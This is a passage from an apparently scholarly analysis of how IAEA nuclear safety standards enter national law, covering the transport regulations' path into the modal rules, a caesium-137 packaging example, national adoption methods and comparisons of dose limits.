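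The number of IAEA safety standards that states have not turned into law is a poor measure of failure, because most of the standards are Safety Guides. A regulator may reasonably leave a guide out of its regulations and use it when judging a licence application. It would be more worrying if states had left out the Requirements, or had copied them into law and then not enforced them.

Tonhauser took a more favourable view than Veuchelen in the same year, arguing that non-binding texts sometimes win more support than treaties. By 2009, 94 states had made a political commitment to a code of conduct on radioactive sources that the General Conference adopted in 2003, while only ten had consented to be bound by the Convention on Nuclear Safety over the same period. This comparison exaggerates the code's advantage. The convention had opened for signature nine years before the code was adopted, and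 many interested states had already joined, so they are not among the ten. It also covers power plants, which most countries do not have, while radioactive sources are used almost everywhere. A government can also commit to a code without changing anything at home.

What some states did next gives Tonhauser's position better support. The United States wrote the code's central terms into its Energy Policy Act of 2005, and its nuclear regulator later issued binding rules for licensees. These steps made a soft-law text enforceable there without a new treaty.

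Vorotilina and Grigoriev (2026), in *The IAEA as a subject of forming norms*, also regard soft law as an effective way to bring national rules together. They describe the IAEA's documents as recommendations that are mandatory in practice. If this is accurate, it answers part of Veuchelen's worry about effectiveness but makes the worry about democracy more serious. A government that can ignore a recommendation in practice has little reason to complain about who wrote it, but if regulators, lenders or neighbours expect compliance, it matters much more that so few states commented on a guide as widely relevant as DS473.

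## Making the transport regulations binding

A company that sends a radioactive source abroad has to follow the IAEA's Transport Regulations, SSR-6, although under the Statute they bind only the Agency and the operations it assists. Other international bodies copy the text almost word for word into the modal rules, the dangerous-goods rules for each means of transport, and treaties and national laws make those rules compulsory.

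The copying starts at the United Nations, where a committee of government experts maintains the UN Model Regulations, a template for transporting all dangerous goods. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) copies the template into its sea code, the IMDG Code, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) copies it into its Technical Instructions for air transport. Certifico's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material / IAEA Ed. 2025* (2026), which reproduces an IAEA notice, describes the sea and air rules as "globally implemented and mandatory" and says land transport is a matter for each government. In Europe, however, three international agreements cover road (ADR), rail (RID) and inland waterways (ADN). Tonhauser also lists a dangerous-goods agreement among the MERCOSUR countries of South America.

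The UN stage keeps radioactive material in the same system as other dangerous goods. This matters because one lorry may carry both, and some cargo is dangerous in two ways (uranium hexafluoride is radioactive and highly corrosive). The UN committee changes very little of the IAEA's text. It once added a chapter based on the IAEA's 2005 edition, and the opening sentence of that chapter differs from the one in today's SSR-6 by two words, "which" for "that" and "persons" for "people".

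### Who decides at each link

| Text | Who decides | What makes it binding | Revised | How a state may depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR-6 | IAEA committees, Commission and Board | Nothing, outside Agency operations | Irregularly: 2012, 2018, 2025 | Freely |
| UN Model Regulations | UN committee of experts | Nothing | Every two years | Freely |
| IMDG Code (sea) | IMO's Maritime Safety Committee | SOLAS convention, chapter VII | Every two years | Object to an amendment, or grant an exemption with equal safety |
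| Technical Instructions (air) | ICAO Council | Annex 18 to the Chicago Convention | Every two years | Notify ICAO of a variation |
| ADR, RID, ADN | Committees of the member states | The three agreements | Every two years | Agree a temporary exception with other members |
| National rules | Legislature or regulator | Domestic penalties | Varies | Only as far as the treaties allow |

SOLAS, the 1974 convention on safety of life at sea, requires ships carrying packaged dangerous goods to comply with the IMDG Code. The code was only a recommendation until 2004. An amendment to it now takes effect on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. The IAEA's committees also treat silence as agreement, but under SOLAS a government that does not object becomes legally bound by the amendment.

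For aircraft, Annex 18 to the 1944 Chicago Convention requires states to take the measures needed to achieve compliance with ICAO's Technical Instructions. A state that adopts a different rule has to notify ICAO, which publishes the difference. Most airlines work from a manual published by their trade association, IATA, and it can be stricter than the law because IATA's own Dangerous Goods Board also adopts changes to it. According to IATA's *Significant Changes and Amendments in the 66th Edition (2025)* (2025), that edition included the board's changes along with all the amendments prepared for ICAO's 2025–2026 instructions.

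Five governments can block an amendment to ADR by objecting within three months. ADR covers only international journeys, but a European Union directive extends ADR, RID and ADN to journeys within member states. ADR is no longer purely European, since Morocco, Tunisia and Nigeria have joined.

The modal rules can also specify who must comply, which paragraph 103 of the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2025) leaves to each government. ADR assigns duties to the consignor (the sender), the carrier, the loader and others, so an inspector knows who is responsible for a violation.

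### One caesium source

Caesium-137 is a radioactive metal used in industrial gauges and in machines that irradiate blood. Suppose a company wants to ship a source with an activity of 1 terabecquerel (TBq), or a trillion radioactive decays a second. The activity determines which kind of package the source needs.

A Type A package is fairly ordinary packaging that has to withstand rain, stacking and a fall of about a metre. A serious crash may break it open, so the Transport Regulations limit its contents. The limit is higher for "special form" material, which is either a solid that cannot disperse or a sealed capsule. The IAEA calls the limit for special form material A1 and the limit for everything else A2.

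Specialists calculate both limits from imagined accidents in which a damaged package exposes someone nearby. They work out what activity would give that person 50 millisieverts to the whole body or 500 to the skin. A1 takes account only of radiation from outside the body. A2 is the lowest result once they also consider breathing in the material, swallowing it and getting it on the skin. An IAEA working group that reviewed the method sets out the inhalation limit as

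Q_C = 50 mSv ÷ (10⁻⁶ × e_inh)

where e_inh is the dose from each becquerel inhaled, and 10⁻⁶ is the share of the package's contents that the person is assumed to breathe in. For 1 TBq of loose caesium, that is a million becquerels.

In the skin scenario, 1 percent of the contents spreads over a square metre, and the person's hands pick up a tenth of that concentration and stay unwashed for five hours. If the contents were 1 TBq, the hands would carry 100,000 becquerels per square centimetre. The Transport Regulations treat a surface as contaminated above 0.4 becquerels per square centimetre.

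In the 2018 edition, which the modal rules currently follow, caesium-137 has an A1 of 2 TBq and an A2 of 0.6 TBq. The company therefore has two possibilities:

- **With a special form certificate.** The source is at half the 2 TBq limit. It can travel in a Type A package under UN number 3332.
- **Without one.** The source is two-thirds above the 0.6 TBq limit. It needs a Type B package, normally under UN number 2916.

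To get the certificate, the designer must show a national authority that the capsule survives tests such as a nine-metre fall and ten minutes at 800°C. If the certificate lapses, the Type A limit falls from 2 TBq to 0.6 TBq even though the capsule is physically the same, which can be a problem for owners of old sources. The new edition also requires designers of special form material to consider ageing, according to WNTI's *SSR-6 (Rev. 2)* (2025).

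A Type B package has to survive a nine-metre drop onto an unyielding surface, a one-metre drop onto a steel bar, and half an hour in a fire at 800°C. A national authority must certify the design, and the contents must match the certificate. The source could still go by air, because a Type B package on an aircraft may hold loose material up to 3,000 times A2, or 1,800 TBq of caesium.

A shipper may also combine the two kinds of material in a Type A package if

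(special form activity ÷ A1) + (other activity ÷ A2) ≤ 1.

The certified 1 TBq source uses up half of this allowance, which leaves room for 0.3 TBq of uncertified caesium.

The 2025 edition probably makes the A2 limit for caesium-137 slightly stricter. The working group proposed lowering it to 0.5 TBq and leaving A1 at 2 TBq, and the new edition contains the group's proposed figures for material whose exact composition is unknown. The 1 TBq source would need the same packages under either limit, but an uncertified source of 0.55 TBq would move from Type A to Type B.

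If the company puts the uncertified 1 TBq source in a Type A package anyway, it violates paragraph 429(b) of SSR-6. The same limit appears in each of the binding texts:

| Journey | Provision breached | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Road, under ADR | 2.2.7.2.4.4 | ADR and national law |
| Rail, under RID | 2.2.7.2.4.4 | The international rail convention, COTIF, and national law |
| Inland waterway, under ADN | 2.2.7.2.4.4 | ADN and national law |
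| Sea | IMDG Code 2.7.2.4.4 | SOLAS chapter VII and national law |
| Air | Technical Instructions, Part 2, 7.2.4.4 | Annex 18 and national law |
| Within the United States | 49 CFR 173.431 | Federal hazardous materials law |

National law appears throughout because a prosecutor would charge the company under the domestic law that implements the treaties.

The breach would be hard to spot because a well-shielded Type A package can give the same reading on a radiation meter as a Type B package. An inspector would have to ask for the special form certificate. Paragraph 309 requires a violation to be investigated and reported only if it breaches the limits on dose rate or contamination, and this package might meet both limits.

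### How long an edition takes to arrive

The IAEA published the 2018 edition in the middle of that year. The UN committee had already prepared an amendment in anticipation, as the ICC Compliance Center noted at the time. The edition then moved through the chain as follows:

| Link | Date for the 2018 edition |
|---|---|
| UN Model Regulations | Committee adopted it on 7 December 2018 |
| Air | In force on 1 January 2021 |
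| European road, rail and waterways | In force on 1 January 2021, with the old rules usable until 30 June |
| Sea | Optional from 1 January 2021, mandatory from 1 June 2022 |
| United States | Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed matching rules in September 2022 |

The UN committee took about half a year, and the air and land rules took another two years. The sea code would normally have become mandatory in January 2022, but the IMO allowed five more months after the pandemic delayed its meetings. Much of the wait comes from the two-year revision cycle, and the wait gives shippers time to retrain staff and replace packages. Most revisions of the air, land and sea rules do not include a new edition of SSR-6, because the IAEA revises its text much less often.

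The 2025 edition is at an early stage of the same process. According to WNTI, the revision began on 5 November 2021, when the IAEA asked member states to review the 2018 text. Under a timetable presented by the Organization of Agreement States (2025), whose members are American states that regulate radioactive material, the IAEA was to submit the new text to the UN between October 2025 and March 2026.

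The UN committee adopts amendments every second December. It adopted its last set on 6 December 2024 (United Nations, 2025), so the next are due in December 2026. The rules for each mode of transport usually take effect about two years later. For example, the committee agreed the changes in the 23rd edition of the Model Regulations in December 2022, and IATA gave 1 January 2025 as their effective date. If this pattern holds, the new caesium limit would reach the air and land rules in January 2029, more than seven years after the review began.

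Even then, shippers will not have to use it at once. WNTI reports a ten-year transition for the new A1 and A2 values. Some packages that were built to the 1985 editions and did not need an authority's approval will also remain usable until the end of 2035. Owners need time to replace packages, which last for decades, but during the transition two shippers could lawfully pack identical sources differently.

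### The delay in United States rules

The United States has often been slower than the international bodies that regulate each mode of transport. The 1996 edition took effect in most international rules in 2001 but in American rules only on 1 October 2004. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules based on the 2009 edition took effect in July 2015, after the IAEA had replaced that edition. The Commission proposed rules to match the 2018 edition four years after it was published.

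Two agencies write the American transport rules. The Department of Transportation regulates shippers and carriers in general, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulates its own licensees and certifies Type B packages. Each has its own table of A1 and A2 values. The agencies have to coordinate their drafts, publish them, answer public comments and estimate the costs, and the IAEA may issue another edition before they finish.

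J. J. Keller's *Table of A1 and A2 values for radionuclides* (2024) shows that, in October 2024, a footnote to the Department's table still cited "SSR-6" with no revision number. That designation refers to the IAEA's *Regulations for the Safe Transport of Radioactive Material* (2012), which the 2018 edition superseded. The footnote alone does not establish which edition applies, because another section of the American rules specifies the edition.

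The delay in adopting the 2018 edition has probably done little harm to ordinary shipments. FindLaw's (2025) copy of the Department's table has the same limits for actinium-225 as the IAEA's 2018 edition. The Department also updates its references to the sea and air rules more often than its own radioactive-material rules, so many imports and exports can follow newer rules. The delay matters more for unusual cargo. The 2018 edition added a category for large contaminated objects that do not fit in any standard package, such as a retired steam generator. Without that category, a shipper may need individual permission.

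A similar delay in adopting the 2025 edition could matter more, because the working group proposed many new limits. For actinium-225, which doctors are testing as a cancer treatment, it proposed cutting A2 from 6 gigabecquerels to 0.7 and raising A1 fivefold. A 3-gigabecquerel vial of actinium solution fits in a Type A package under the present American table but would need a Type B package under the proposed value. The ten-year transition should prevent an immediate conflict, since it is slightly longer than the American delay in adopting the 1996 edition.

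Canada avoids most of this rulemaking because its regulations refer to the IAEA text "as amended". According to the ICC Compliance Center, a new edition applies two years after publication or six months after it is available in both English and French, whichever is later. The drawback is that a committee in Vienna largely determines the content of a Canadian rule, though Canada can use the two years to change its own regulation if it objects.

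Other national tables can be out of date in less obvious ways. *A1/A2 for Some of the Radioisotopes*, published by India's nuclear regulator, AERB, gives the familiar 2 and 0.6 TBq for caesium-137, but its A1 for californium-252 is 0.05 TBq, half the figure in the IAEA's 2018 edition. The table is undated and probably comes from an older edition. In this case the old figure is stricter, so a shipper who relied on it would choose a stronger package than necessary.

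### Why carriers want one rulebook

Countries have a practical reason to use the same transport rules, because a package may travel by lorry, ship and rail through three countries. If each country tested packages differently, the shipper would have to repack the radioactive source at the border, which is expensive and exposes workers to radiation. Hospitals and exporters would quickly complain to a government that insisted on its own package design.

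A power plant, by contrast, stays in one country under one regulator. Its operator may benefit from international standards, but does not need national rules on equipment such as backup generators to match those of other countries. This is probably the main reason the transport rules are mandatory in so many places while the standards for reactor design are not.

The IAEA also did not have to negotiate a separate treaty on radioactive cargo, because governments already had SOLAS for ships and the Chicago Convention for aircraft, which they needed for other reasons. Airline staff and port inspectors who check batteries and chemicals can also check packages shipped under SSR-6.

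Because later bodies change so little, the IAEA's transport committee has most of the influence over the content. WNTI reports that the IAEA accepted a significant number of WNTI's proposals for the 2025 edition and none that WNTI considered inappropriate. This is the industry's own account, and some of its proposals only clarified wording. But if the account is roughly right, companies that ship nuclear material have strongly influenced rules that governments will later enforce against them.

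One industry proposal dates back to 1994, when WNTI's consultant Pierre Malésys presented a paper on waste that qualified for simpler packaging except that its unshielded dose rate was too high. The 2025 edition provides for such waste in a Type B(M) package, whose design every country on the route has to approve. Malésys writes that WNTI preferred another option and that the final provisions differ greatly from its first proposal. The governments on the committee evidently did not accept everything industry asked for.

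The IAEA notice on Certifico's site describes millions of shipments a day and no transport incident in more than 60 years that caused "a significant radiological hazard". This is encouraging, but the Agency is assessing its own system, and the absence of a "significant" hazard does not rule out serious mistakes. In January 2023, a caesium-137 capsule of 19 gigabecquerels fell from a lorry in Western Australia after the gauge holding it came apart, and searchers found it beside the road on 1 February. Its activity was under 1 percent of the special form limit, but choosing the right type of package does not help much if a bolt comes loose.

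### National variations and refused shipments

The chain produces similar but not identical rules. States publish variations to the air rules, which can change mid-edition. In May 2025, IATA updated its lists of state and airline variations four months after its manual took effect, according to Lion Technology's *IATA Posts Updates to 2025 Dangerous Goods Regulations* (2025). ADR also allows a country to restrict or prohibit dangerous goods for reasons other than safety during carriage. A shipper with a correct package may still need to check the rules of every country on the route.

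SSR-6 allows a special arrangement for cargo that cannot practicably meet the normal rules. The shipper must show that the shipment will be at least as safe overall as it would be under the normal rules. Every country the cargo enters or passes through must also approve, except those it only flies over without a scheduled stop, so a single refusal could block the shipment. If the caesium source had lost its certificate and no suitable Type B package existed, a special arrangement might be the only lawful way to move it.

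Security is also largely outside SSR-6, which does not specify routes or physical protection, although the material is expected to be kept secure. The modal rules add security plans for sources above certain thresholds (1 TBq for caesium-137). The example source therefore needs a security plan even if a certificate lowers its packaging requirements, since the certificate does not make the source less attractive to thieves.

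Carriers can also refuse a package that meets every rule. An airline may announce that it does not accept radioactive cargo, and a shipping line may decide that a few packages a year do not justify training its crews. Some refusals come from fear of radiation or from a port's own policy. The IAEA formed an international steering committee on the problem in 2006.

A refusal can do harm because some medical isotopes decay quickly. Molybdenum-99, the source of hospitals' most widely used diagnostic isotope, loses more than a fifth of its activity every day. The shipper can look for another carrier, but neither SSR-6 nor the modal rules oblige anyone to accept the package.

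## Putting the standards into national law

Treaties bring the IAEA's transport standards into national law through the international rules for each mode of transport. No treaties do the same for its standards for reactors and hospitals, so officials in each country have to decide how to apply them. They can cite the IAEA text in a law or regulation, copy its wording into a regulation, attach an adapted version to a licence, or keep it outside the law and use it as a benchmark when assessing a plant. Many countries combine these methods.

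Each method needs a law that sets up a regulatory body and gives it power to issue rules, grant licences, inspect and punish. For example, the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's *Regulations on the Safety of Nuclear Power Plants Operation* (2020) were issued under a 2001 ordinance.

### Four methods and their costs

| Method | What binds the operator | Main cost | How to adopt a new edition |
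|---|---|---|---|
| Citing the standard | The IAEA text, through the law that cites it | Users need a foreign document, and a fixed citation goes out of date | Change the citation, or do nothing if the law cites the text "as amended" |
| Copying the text | The national regulation | Drafting and translation | Amend the regulation |
| Licence condition | The licence of one facility | Separate work for each licence | Amend each licence |
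| Benchmark | Only the regulator's decision on the case | Skilled assessors, and less certainty for operators | Revise the regulator's guide |

Citing a standard takes the least drafting. Canada's transport regulations cite SSR-6 "as amended", which takes in later changes, but some constitutions do not allow a legislature to let a foreign body make future changes to the law. Citing one fixed edition avoids that problem, though the law may then refer to a text that has since been withdrawn. In *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion*, a study for the Canadian regulator, Basic and Vrbanic (2015) found that the regulator's design rules for power plants still referred to an IAEA document that the Agency had withdrawn without replacing.

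Copying gives inspectors and courts a text in their own language, and the copy can be very close to the original. The 2004 edition of the Pakistan Nuclear Regulatory Authority's regulations defines an accident in almost the same words as the IAEA's safety glossary. The drafter should still name who has to comply where the IAEA text does not. A Chinese draft rule on operating power plants, *核动力厂调试和运行安全规定（征求意见稿）* (2021), requires the operator to submit organizational changes that matter for safety and names the National Nuclear Safety Administration, which issued the draft, as the recipient.

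The official should also write to the IAEA's publishing section for permission before copying anything. The Agency holds the copyright in its publications, and its standard notice requires permission to use all or part of a text, usually with a royalty agreement. It welcomes proposals for non-commercial reproductions and translations and considers them case by case.

The Netherlands makes IAEA standards binding through licence conditions. Its Nuclear Safety Rules are IAEA Requirements and Guides adapted to Dutch circumstances, and they bind a facility only if its licence refers to them, according to the *Report to the 10th Review Meeting of the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025) by ANVS, the Dutch regulator. The rules currently apply only to Borssele, the country's one operating nuclear power plant.

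This suits a country with few facilities that differ from one another, but changing a licence takes time. ANVS normally has six months to turn a complete application into a draft decision, and the public then has six weeks to comment. Opponents have another six weeks to appeal against the final decision, and the highest administrative court can take up to a year to rule. A country with twenty reactors might have to repeat this process for each reactor to adopt one new edition.

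ANVS also publishes guidelines on reactor design and operation that work as a benchmark. They show applicants what ANVS considers the best available technology, but applicants are not bound by them. ANVS itself is expected to follow the guidelines and may depart from them only if the alternative is equally safe. Judging that takes engineers who understand both designs, so benchmarking is a poor choice for a regulator that does not yet have such engineers.

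### One design requirement in several countries

The wording of an IAEA standard can change a lot when a country writes it into national rules. One example is Requirement 25 of SSR-2/1, on the "single failure criterion", under which safety equipment must still work if any one component breaks. If cooling a reactor takes two pumps, the plant needs at least three.

Basic and Vrbanic set out the IAEA text and several national versions as they stood in 2015. The versions differ most on passive components, such as pipes, which work without an outside signal or power supply.

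| Text | Origin | Which passive components may fail in the analysis | Other exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA, Requirement 25 | – | All, unless failure is "very unlikely" and the accident would not affect the component's function | None stated |
| China, HAF 102 (2004) | Close copy of the IAEA's 2000 edition | All, unless the component is of "extremely high quality" and the accident would not affect it | "Exceptional", with a clear justification |
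| Canada, REGDOC-2.5.2 | The regulator's own text, close to the IAEA's | All, unless makers built the component to high standards, operators maintain it and the accident would not affect it | "Infrequent", with a clear justification |
| Russia, NP-001-97 | Russia's own rule | Only those with moving mechanical parts | None in the definition |

A check valve is passive but has a moving flap, so its failure counts under all four texts. A pipe has no moving parts, so the Russian definition excludes a broken pipe in a safety system, while the IAEA, Chinese and Canadian texts require a designer to justify ignoring one.

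The texts also differ on maintenance. The Chinese and Canadian versions require the designer to assume the worst equipment line-up that the plant's rules permit, including equipment out for repair. If the plant may run with one pump under repair, the designer must assume that pump is unavailable and that another fails, so a system that needs two pumps requires four. Requirement 25 does not mention maintenance, which SSR-2/1 covers under Requirement 29, calling for designs that allow maintenance during operation without significantly reducing reliability. An official who copied only Requirement 25 could therefore leave room for dispute over whether the fourth pump is required.

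The guidance in Canada's version allows exceptions during testing and maintenance, for instance if the work takes less time than the plant would have before needing the system. The operator must also support the exception with a reliability argument.

SSR-2/1 applies the single failure criterion to each safety group but does not define "safety group". The IAEA's glossary defines it as all the equipment that deals with a particular initiating event. A country that copies the Requirement should copy the definition too, or an operator may argue that the criterion applies to something narrower.

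In the Netherlands, an adapted IAEA text would bind the Borssele nuclear power plant if the plant's licence cited it. The Dutch regulator, ANVS, now plans to drop the adapted versions and cite the IAEA Requirements directly in licence conditions as each licence comes up for change. This will save the work of adapting each new edition, but each licence condition will need to make the licensee responsible for meeting the Requirements it cites.

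### Outdated editions

China's 2004 design rule copied an edition that the IAEA replaced in 2012, according to a 2023 IAEA report on applying its design principles to new plants. China issued a new HAF 102 on 26 October 2016, according to the bookseller's listing *HAF102-2016 English PDF*. The IAEA revised its own standard the same year, after Fukushima.

China's rule on operating power plants took much longer. The National Nuclear Safety Administration's explanatory note, *《核动力厂调试和运行安全规定（征求意见稿）》编制说明*, states that the regulator modelled the 2004 rule on an IAEA text from 2000. The IAEA replaced that text in 2011 and revised it again in 2016, adding or changing material on ageing equipment, severe accidents and licence renewal. China published its draft replacement in November 2021. Pakistan went 16 years between the 2004 and 2020 editions of its operating regulations.

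A regulator can use licences and reviews to ask for more than an old regulation requires, so plants may meet newer standards even where the regulation is out of date. But an operator that resists can cite the regulation, and the regulator may have no binding text to support its request.

A general duty to keep rules current may not prevent such delays. Article 8 of the *Nuclear Safety Law of the People's Republic of China* makes nuclear safety standards mandatory and requires authorities to revise them "in due time", without setting a deadline. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) reviews its nuclear regulations over a five-year period, according to the law firm Al Tamimi & Company's *UAE preparing for the era of Nuclear Power Supply*. Compliance with a fixed period is easier to check, but the regulator only has to review the text, not change it.

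### "Should" turned into "shall"

A drafter who changes the "should" statements in a Safety Guide to "shall" removes the alternatives that the guide allows. For example, if the advice to test every delivery of generator fuel became mandatory, an operator that used an equally good method to keep its fuel clean instead would be breaking the law, and inspectors would have to spend time on the violation.

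The Dutch system runs some of this risk because the Nuclear Safety Rules include adapted Guides as well as Requirements, and a licence condition can make either binding. ANVS's plan would put the Requirements into licence conditions and the relevant Guides into its non-binding guidelines.

China has long kept requirements and recommendations separate. The National Nuclear Safety Administration's *核电厂设计安全规定* (1991), an early version of the design rule, covered only what a design had to achieve and left the methods to guides. A plant could use another method if it proved to the regulator that the method was safe. An official who wants to include a recommendation in a binding regulation can add the same exception.

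### A country's first power plant

A country introducing nuclear power has to write its rules while choosing a reactor and training its regulators. The IAEA's *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years, even under the best conditions, to go from first considering nuclear power to operating a plant.

The UAE moved quickly at the start. It published its nuclear policy in April 2008 and passed a nuclear law establishing its regulator in September 2009, according to an IAEA review team that visited in 2011. In December 2009 it chose a South Korean group to build four reactors at Barakah. The regulator approved construction of the first two in July 2012, after an 18-month review. The regulator has written at least 20 regulations for the programme and considers internationally recognised standards when writing them, Nuclear Engineering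 International reported.

Such regulations do not settle everything a licensing engineer needs to decide. Under Requirement 20 of SSR-2/1, designers must work out a set of design extension conditions, which are accidents worse than those a plant's ordinary safety systems are built for. They must use engineering judgement and two kinds of analysis, but the Requirement does not list the accidents. The IAEA reports that some regulators supply a list, which commonly includes a complete loss of alternating current and a total loss of feedwater to the steam generators. Finland divides design extension conditions into three groups and puts core-melt accidents in a separate category, while the IAEA counts core-melt accidents as design extension conditions. Two countries that copy Requirement 20 exactly could therefore still disagree about which rules apply to a melted core.

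The vendor's country usually has rules that fill such gaps. Rostechnadzor's *nuclear power plants*, a list of Russian regulations, includes separate documents on pipelines, welding and checking metal. Basic and Vrbanic found that the Korean design team for Barakah organized its preliminary safety report according to two American regulatory guides. The Korean reactor is descended from an American design, which helps explain the choice. Countries with long experience also use other countries' rules. ANVS is generally satisfied with the IAEA standards but finds them less detailed than some national systems, and it often uses American and German documents alongside them.

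Türkiye shows how a newcomer can combine these sources. Its first plant, at Akkuyu on the Mediterranean coast, is a Russian design that a Russian-owned company is building and will operate. The Turkish regulator had the company propose a list of rules for licensing the plant, drawn from Turkish regulations, IAEA standards and Russian rules. The company also had to name a reference plant, an existing project of the same design, and chose one at Novovoronezh in Russia. A reference plant lets a new regulator build on another authority's review, but that review does not cover conditions at the new site. Novovoronezh is far inland, while Akkuyu is in an earthquake-prone country and takes its cooling water from a warm sea.

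A mixed list needs an order of precedence because the rules on it can conflict. Under the 2015 wording, a Russian designer could leave a broken safety-system pipe out of the single failure analysis, while under Requirement 25 the designer would have to justify the omission. Without an order of precedence, the company and the regulator will probably argue during the licence review about which text prevails. It makes sense to put national law first and the IAEA Requirements second, and to use the vendor's rules for detail that neither contains. The vendor's rules should come last because the vendor knows them far better than the new regulator does and has a commercial interest in how they are read.

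Translation adds to the difficulty. Basic and Vrbanic's English version of the Russian definition of a single failure refers to "active or passive elements moving mechanical parts". The Russian original includes the word for "having", so it covers passive elements only if they have moving parts. An engineer reading only the English could reasonably conclude that the definition covers every pipe.

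The IAEA issues safety standards in Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. Egypt, which is also building a Russian plant, can use the official Arabic versions where they exist, but Türkiye and Bangladesh must translate the standards themselves. Some errors are hard to avoid because terms in one language do not always have exact equivalents in another. Spanish, for example, uses *seguridad* for both safety and security, so a careless translation could give a safety inspector's duties to the police. A regulator can catch many of these mistakes by having an engineer who did not translate the text check it against the English, clause by clause.

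### Legislative assistance

The IAEA helps countries that ask with their nuclear laws. Carl Stoiber, an American nuclear lawyer, described the procedure in the IAEA's bulletin in 2003:

1. The country writes a first draft, usually in English.
2. The Agency's legal office has an expert check whether the draft is clear and enforceable, whether it matches international practice (mainly the safety standards), and whether it complies with the treaties the country has joined or may join.
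3. Lawyers and technical experts from both sides can then meet for several days, usually in Vienna, to go through the comments.
4. The country revises the draft, and the Agency may review it again or meet legislators.

The country remains responsible for the wording. The Agency once tried to write a model law that any state could adopt, but gave up because legal systems and circumstances differed too much. Stoiber also warned against copying another country's law, which would be "difficult or impossible to apply in practice" if it did not fit the rest of the legal system. A copied law might, for example, give powers to a court or ministry that the country does not have.

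Drafters can also make mistakes by copying definitions from treaties. In the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a "nuclear installation" is a land-based civil nuclear power plant and its associated facilities on the same site. The Vienna Convention on nuclear liability defines the term more broadly. A law that used the narrower definition throughout could leave a research reactor outside its compensation rules.

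The IAEA's *Nuclear Law Institute* (2022) has newer figures on this help. From 2011 to 2020 the Agency gave individual help to 86 states, 26 of which were drafting nuclear legislation for the first time. This is not a decline from Tonhauser's count of more than 100 states, which covers the whole programme up to 2009. By August 2020, 35 of the 86 had enacted laws, 15 had drafts going through national approval, 29 were still drafting, and seven had the matter under consideration or on hold. The Agency also had work plans for legislation with nearly 110 states.

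Of the 143 states with national technical cooperation programmes, 117 had specific nuclear laws. Having such a law does not show that the state enforces it, and Stoiber considered effective implementation even more important than passing the law.

Even a well-copied regulation can be nearly useless if the regulator is short of staff. To enforce Requirement 25, a regulator needs people who can follow an analysis of each component in each safety group and notice what the designer left out. The UAE had more than 200 staff and outside experts working on its first construction review. A regulator with five engineers could publish the same regulation, but it would largely have to rely on the vendor's assurance that the plant complied. A country with so few staff should probably adopt fewer rules at first, starting with those for the radiation sources already in its hospitals and factories, and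 hire inspectors before it copies the reactor standards.

### The Euratom basic safety standards directive

Members of the European Union have less choice about radiation protection, because a Euratom directive adopted on 5 December 2013 (2013/59/Euratom) sets basic safety standards that every member state must put into national law. The directive replaced five earlier ones. ANVS reports that the Netherlands put the directive into national law with a decree and supporting regulations in February 2018.

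The directive and the IAEA's Safety Requirements on radiation protection, GSR Part 3, have much the same content because both draw on the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of experts, and because the European Commission co-sponsored the IAEA text. Both require that a use of radiation do more good than harm, that doses be as low as reasonably achievable, and that nobody's dose from planned activities exceed certain limits.

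The dose limits for workers differ slightly. GSR Part 3 allows an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, with no more than 50 in any one year. The directive sets the limit at 20 in any single year, though a state may authorize up to 50 in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 20. A worker who received 30 millisieverts one year and 10 the next would be within the IAEA limit, but in the EU the employer would have broken the law unless the authorities had approved the higher dose.

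States may also be stricter than the directive. The Netherlands applies the usual limit of 1 millisievert a year for members of the public, but refuses to license any single activity that would give someone more than 0.1 millisievert a year.

The main difference from the IAEA standards is enforcement. A member state must send its draft rules to the European Commission, which can recommend changes. If the state fails to put the directive into law, the Commission can take it to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines.

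Euratom has a separate directive on the safety of nuclear installations, which it strengthened in 2014 after Fukushima. The directive requires independent regulators and a safety review of each plant at least every ten years, but nothing as specific as the single failure criterion. EU governments therefore still decide how to adopt the IAEA's requirements on reactor design.

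## Selective adoption by established regulators

The US Atomic Energy Commission issued radiation protection rules in January 1957, six months before the IAEA's Statute took effect. Britain had opened its first nuclear power station in 1956. Countries that started this early had nothing to copy, so they wrote their own rules. Their regulators rarely replace those rules wholesale with an IAEA text. They compare the two, change what they think is worth changing in their own rules, and defend the rest as equally safe. This avoids disrupting rules that work, but it also lets a regulator leave out IAEA provisions that would be expensive or awkward to adopt.

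### The American worker dose limit

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows a worker to receive up to 50 millisieverts (mSv) of radiation a year, or 250 mSv over five years. The IAEA standards limit workers to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, or 100 mSv in total.

Both figures come from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which recommended 50 mSv in 1977 and lowered that to 20 mSv around 1990. The NRC was then finishing a major revision of its rules, which it issued in 1991. It adopted the ICRP's newer limit for the public, 1 mSv a year, but kept the 50 mSv limit for workers. In a proposed rule of July 2026, the NRC attributes that choice to its "regulatory experience" without elaborating.

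A worker who received the full American limit every year for 40 years would accumulate 2,000 mSv, compared with 800 mSv at the IAEA's average limit. In the 2026 proposal, the NRC estimates public risk at 5 fatal cancers per 10,000 people for each 10 mSv. At that rate, these doses would add about 10 and 4 percentage points, respectively, to a person's risk of dying from cancer, which is normally about 20 percent.

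In practice, the NRC reports, workers "rarely approach even small fractions" of the limits, and it credits employers' efforts to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Employers must make reasonable efforts to reduce doses even when everyone is already below the limit. As long as they do, doses can be much the same under a limit of 50 as under a limit of 20.

### The revision that the NRC dropped

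The NRC's staff recommended in 2008 that the agency align its rules with the ICRP's latest advice, and in 2012 they proposed lowering the dose limit for workers to 20 mSv a year. The commissioners who head the agency rejected the lower limit and refused to give up the rem, the American unit of dose, which equals 10 mSv. But they let the staff continue with newer methods of calculating doses.

NRC staff asked for public comments in 2014 and received more than 90 individual letters and almost 3,000 form letters, most of which opposed a revision. In its notice ending the project, the NRC (2016) reported that opponents argued that existing rules already protected people, that the industry did more than the rules required, and that changes would be costly for little or no gain in safety. The NRC agreed that its rules still gave "adequate protection" and said the work so far had not led its staff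 to recommend a new rule.

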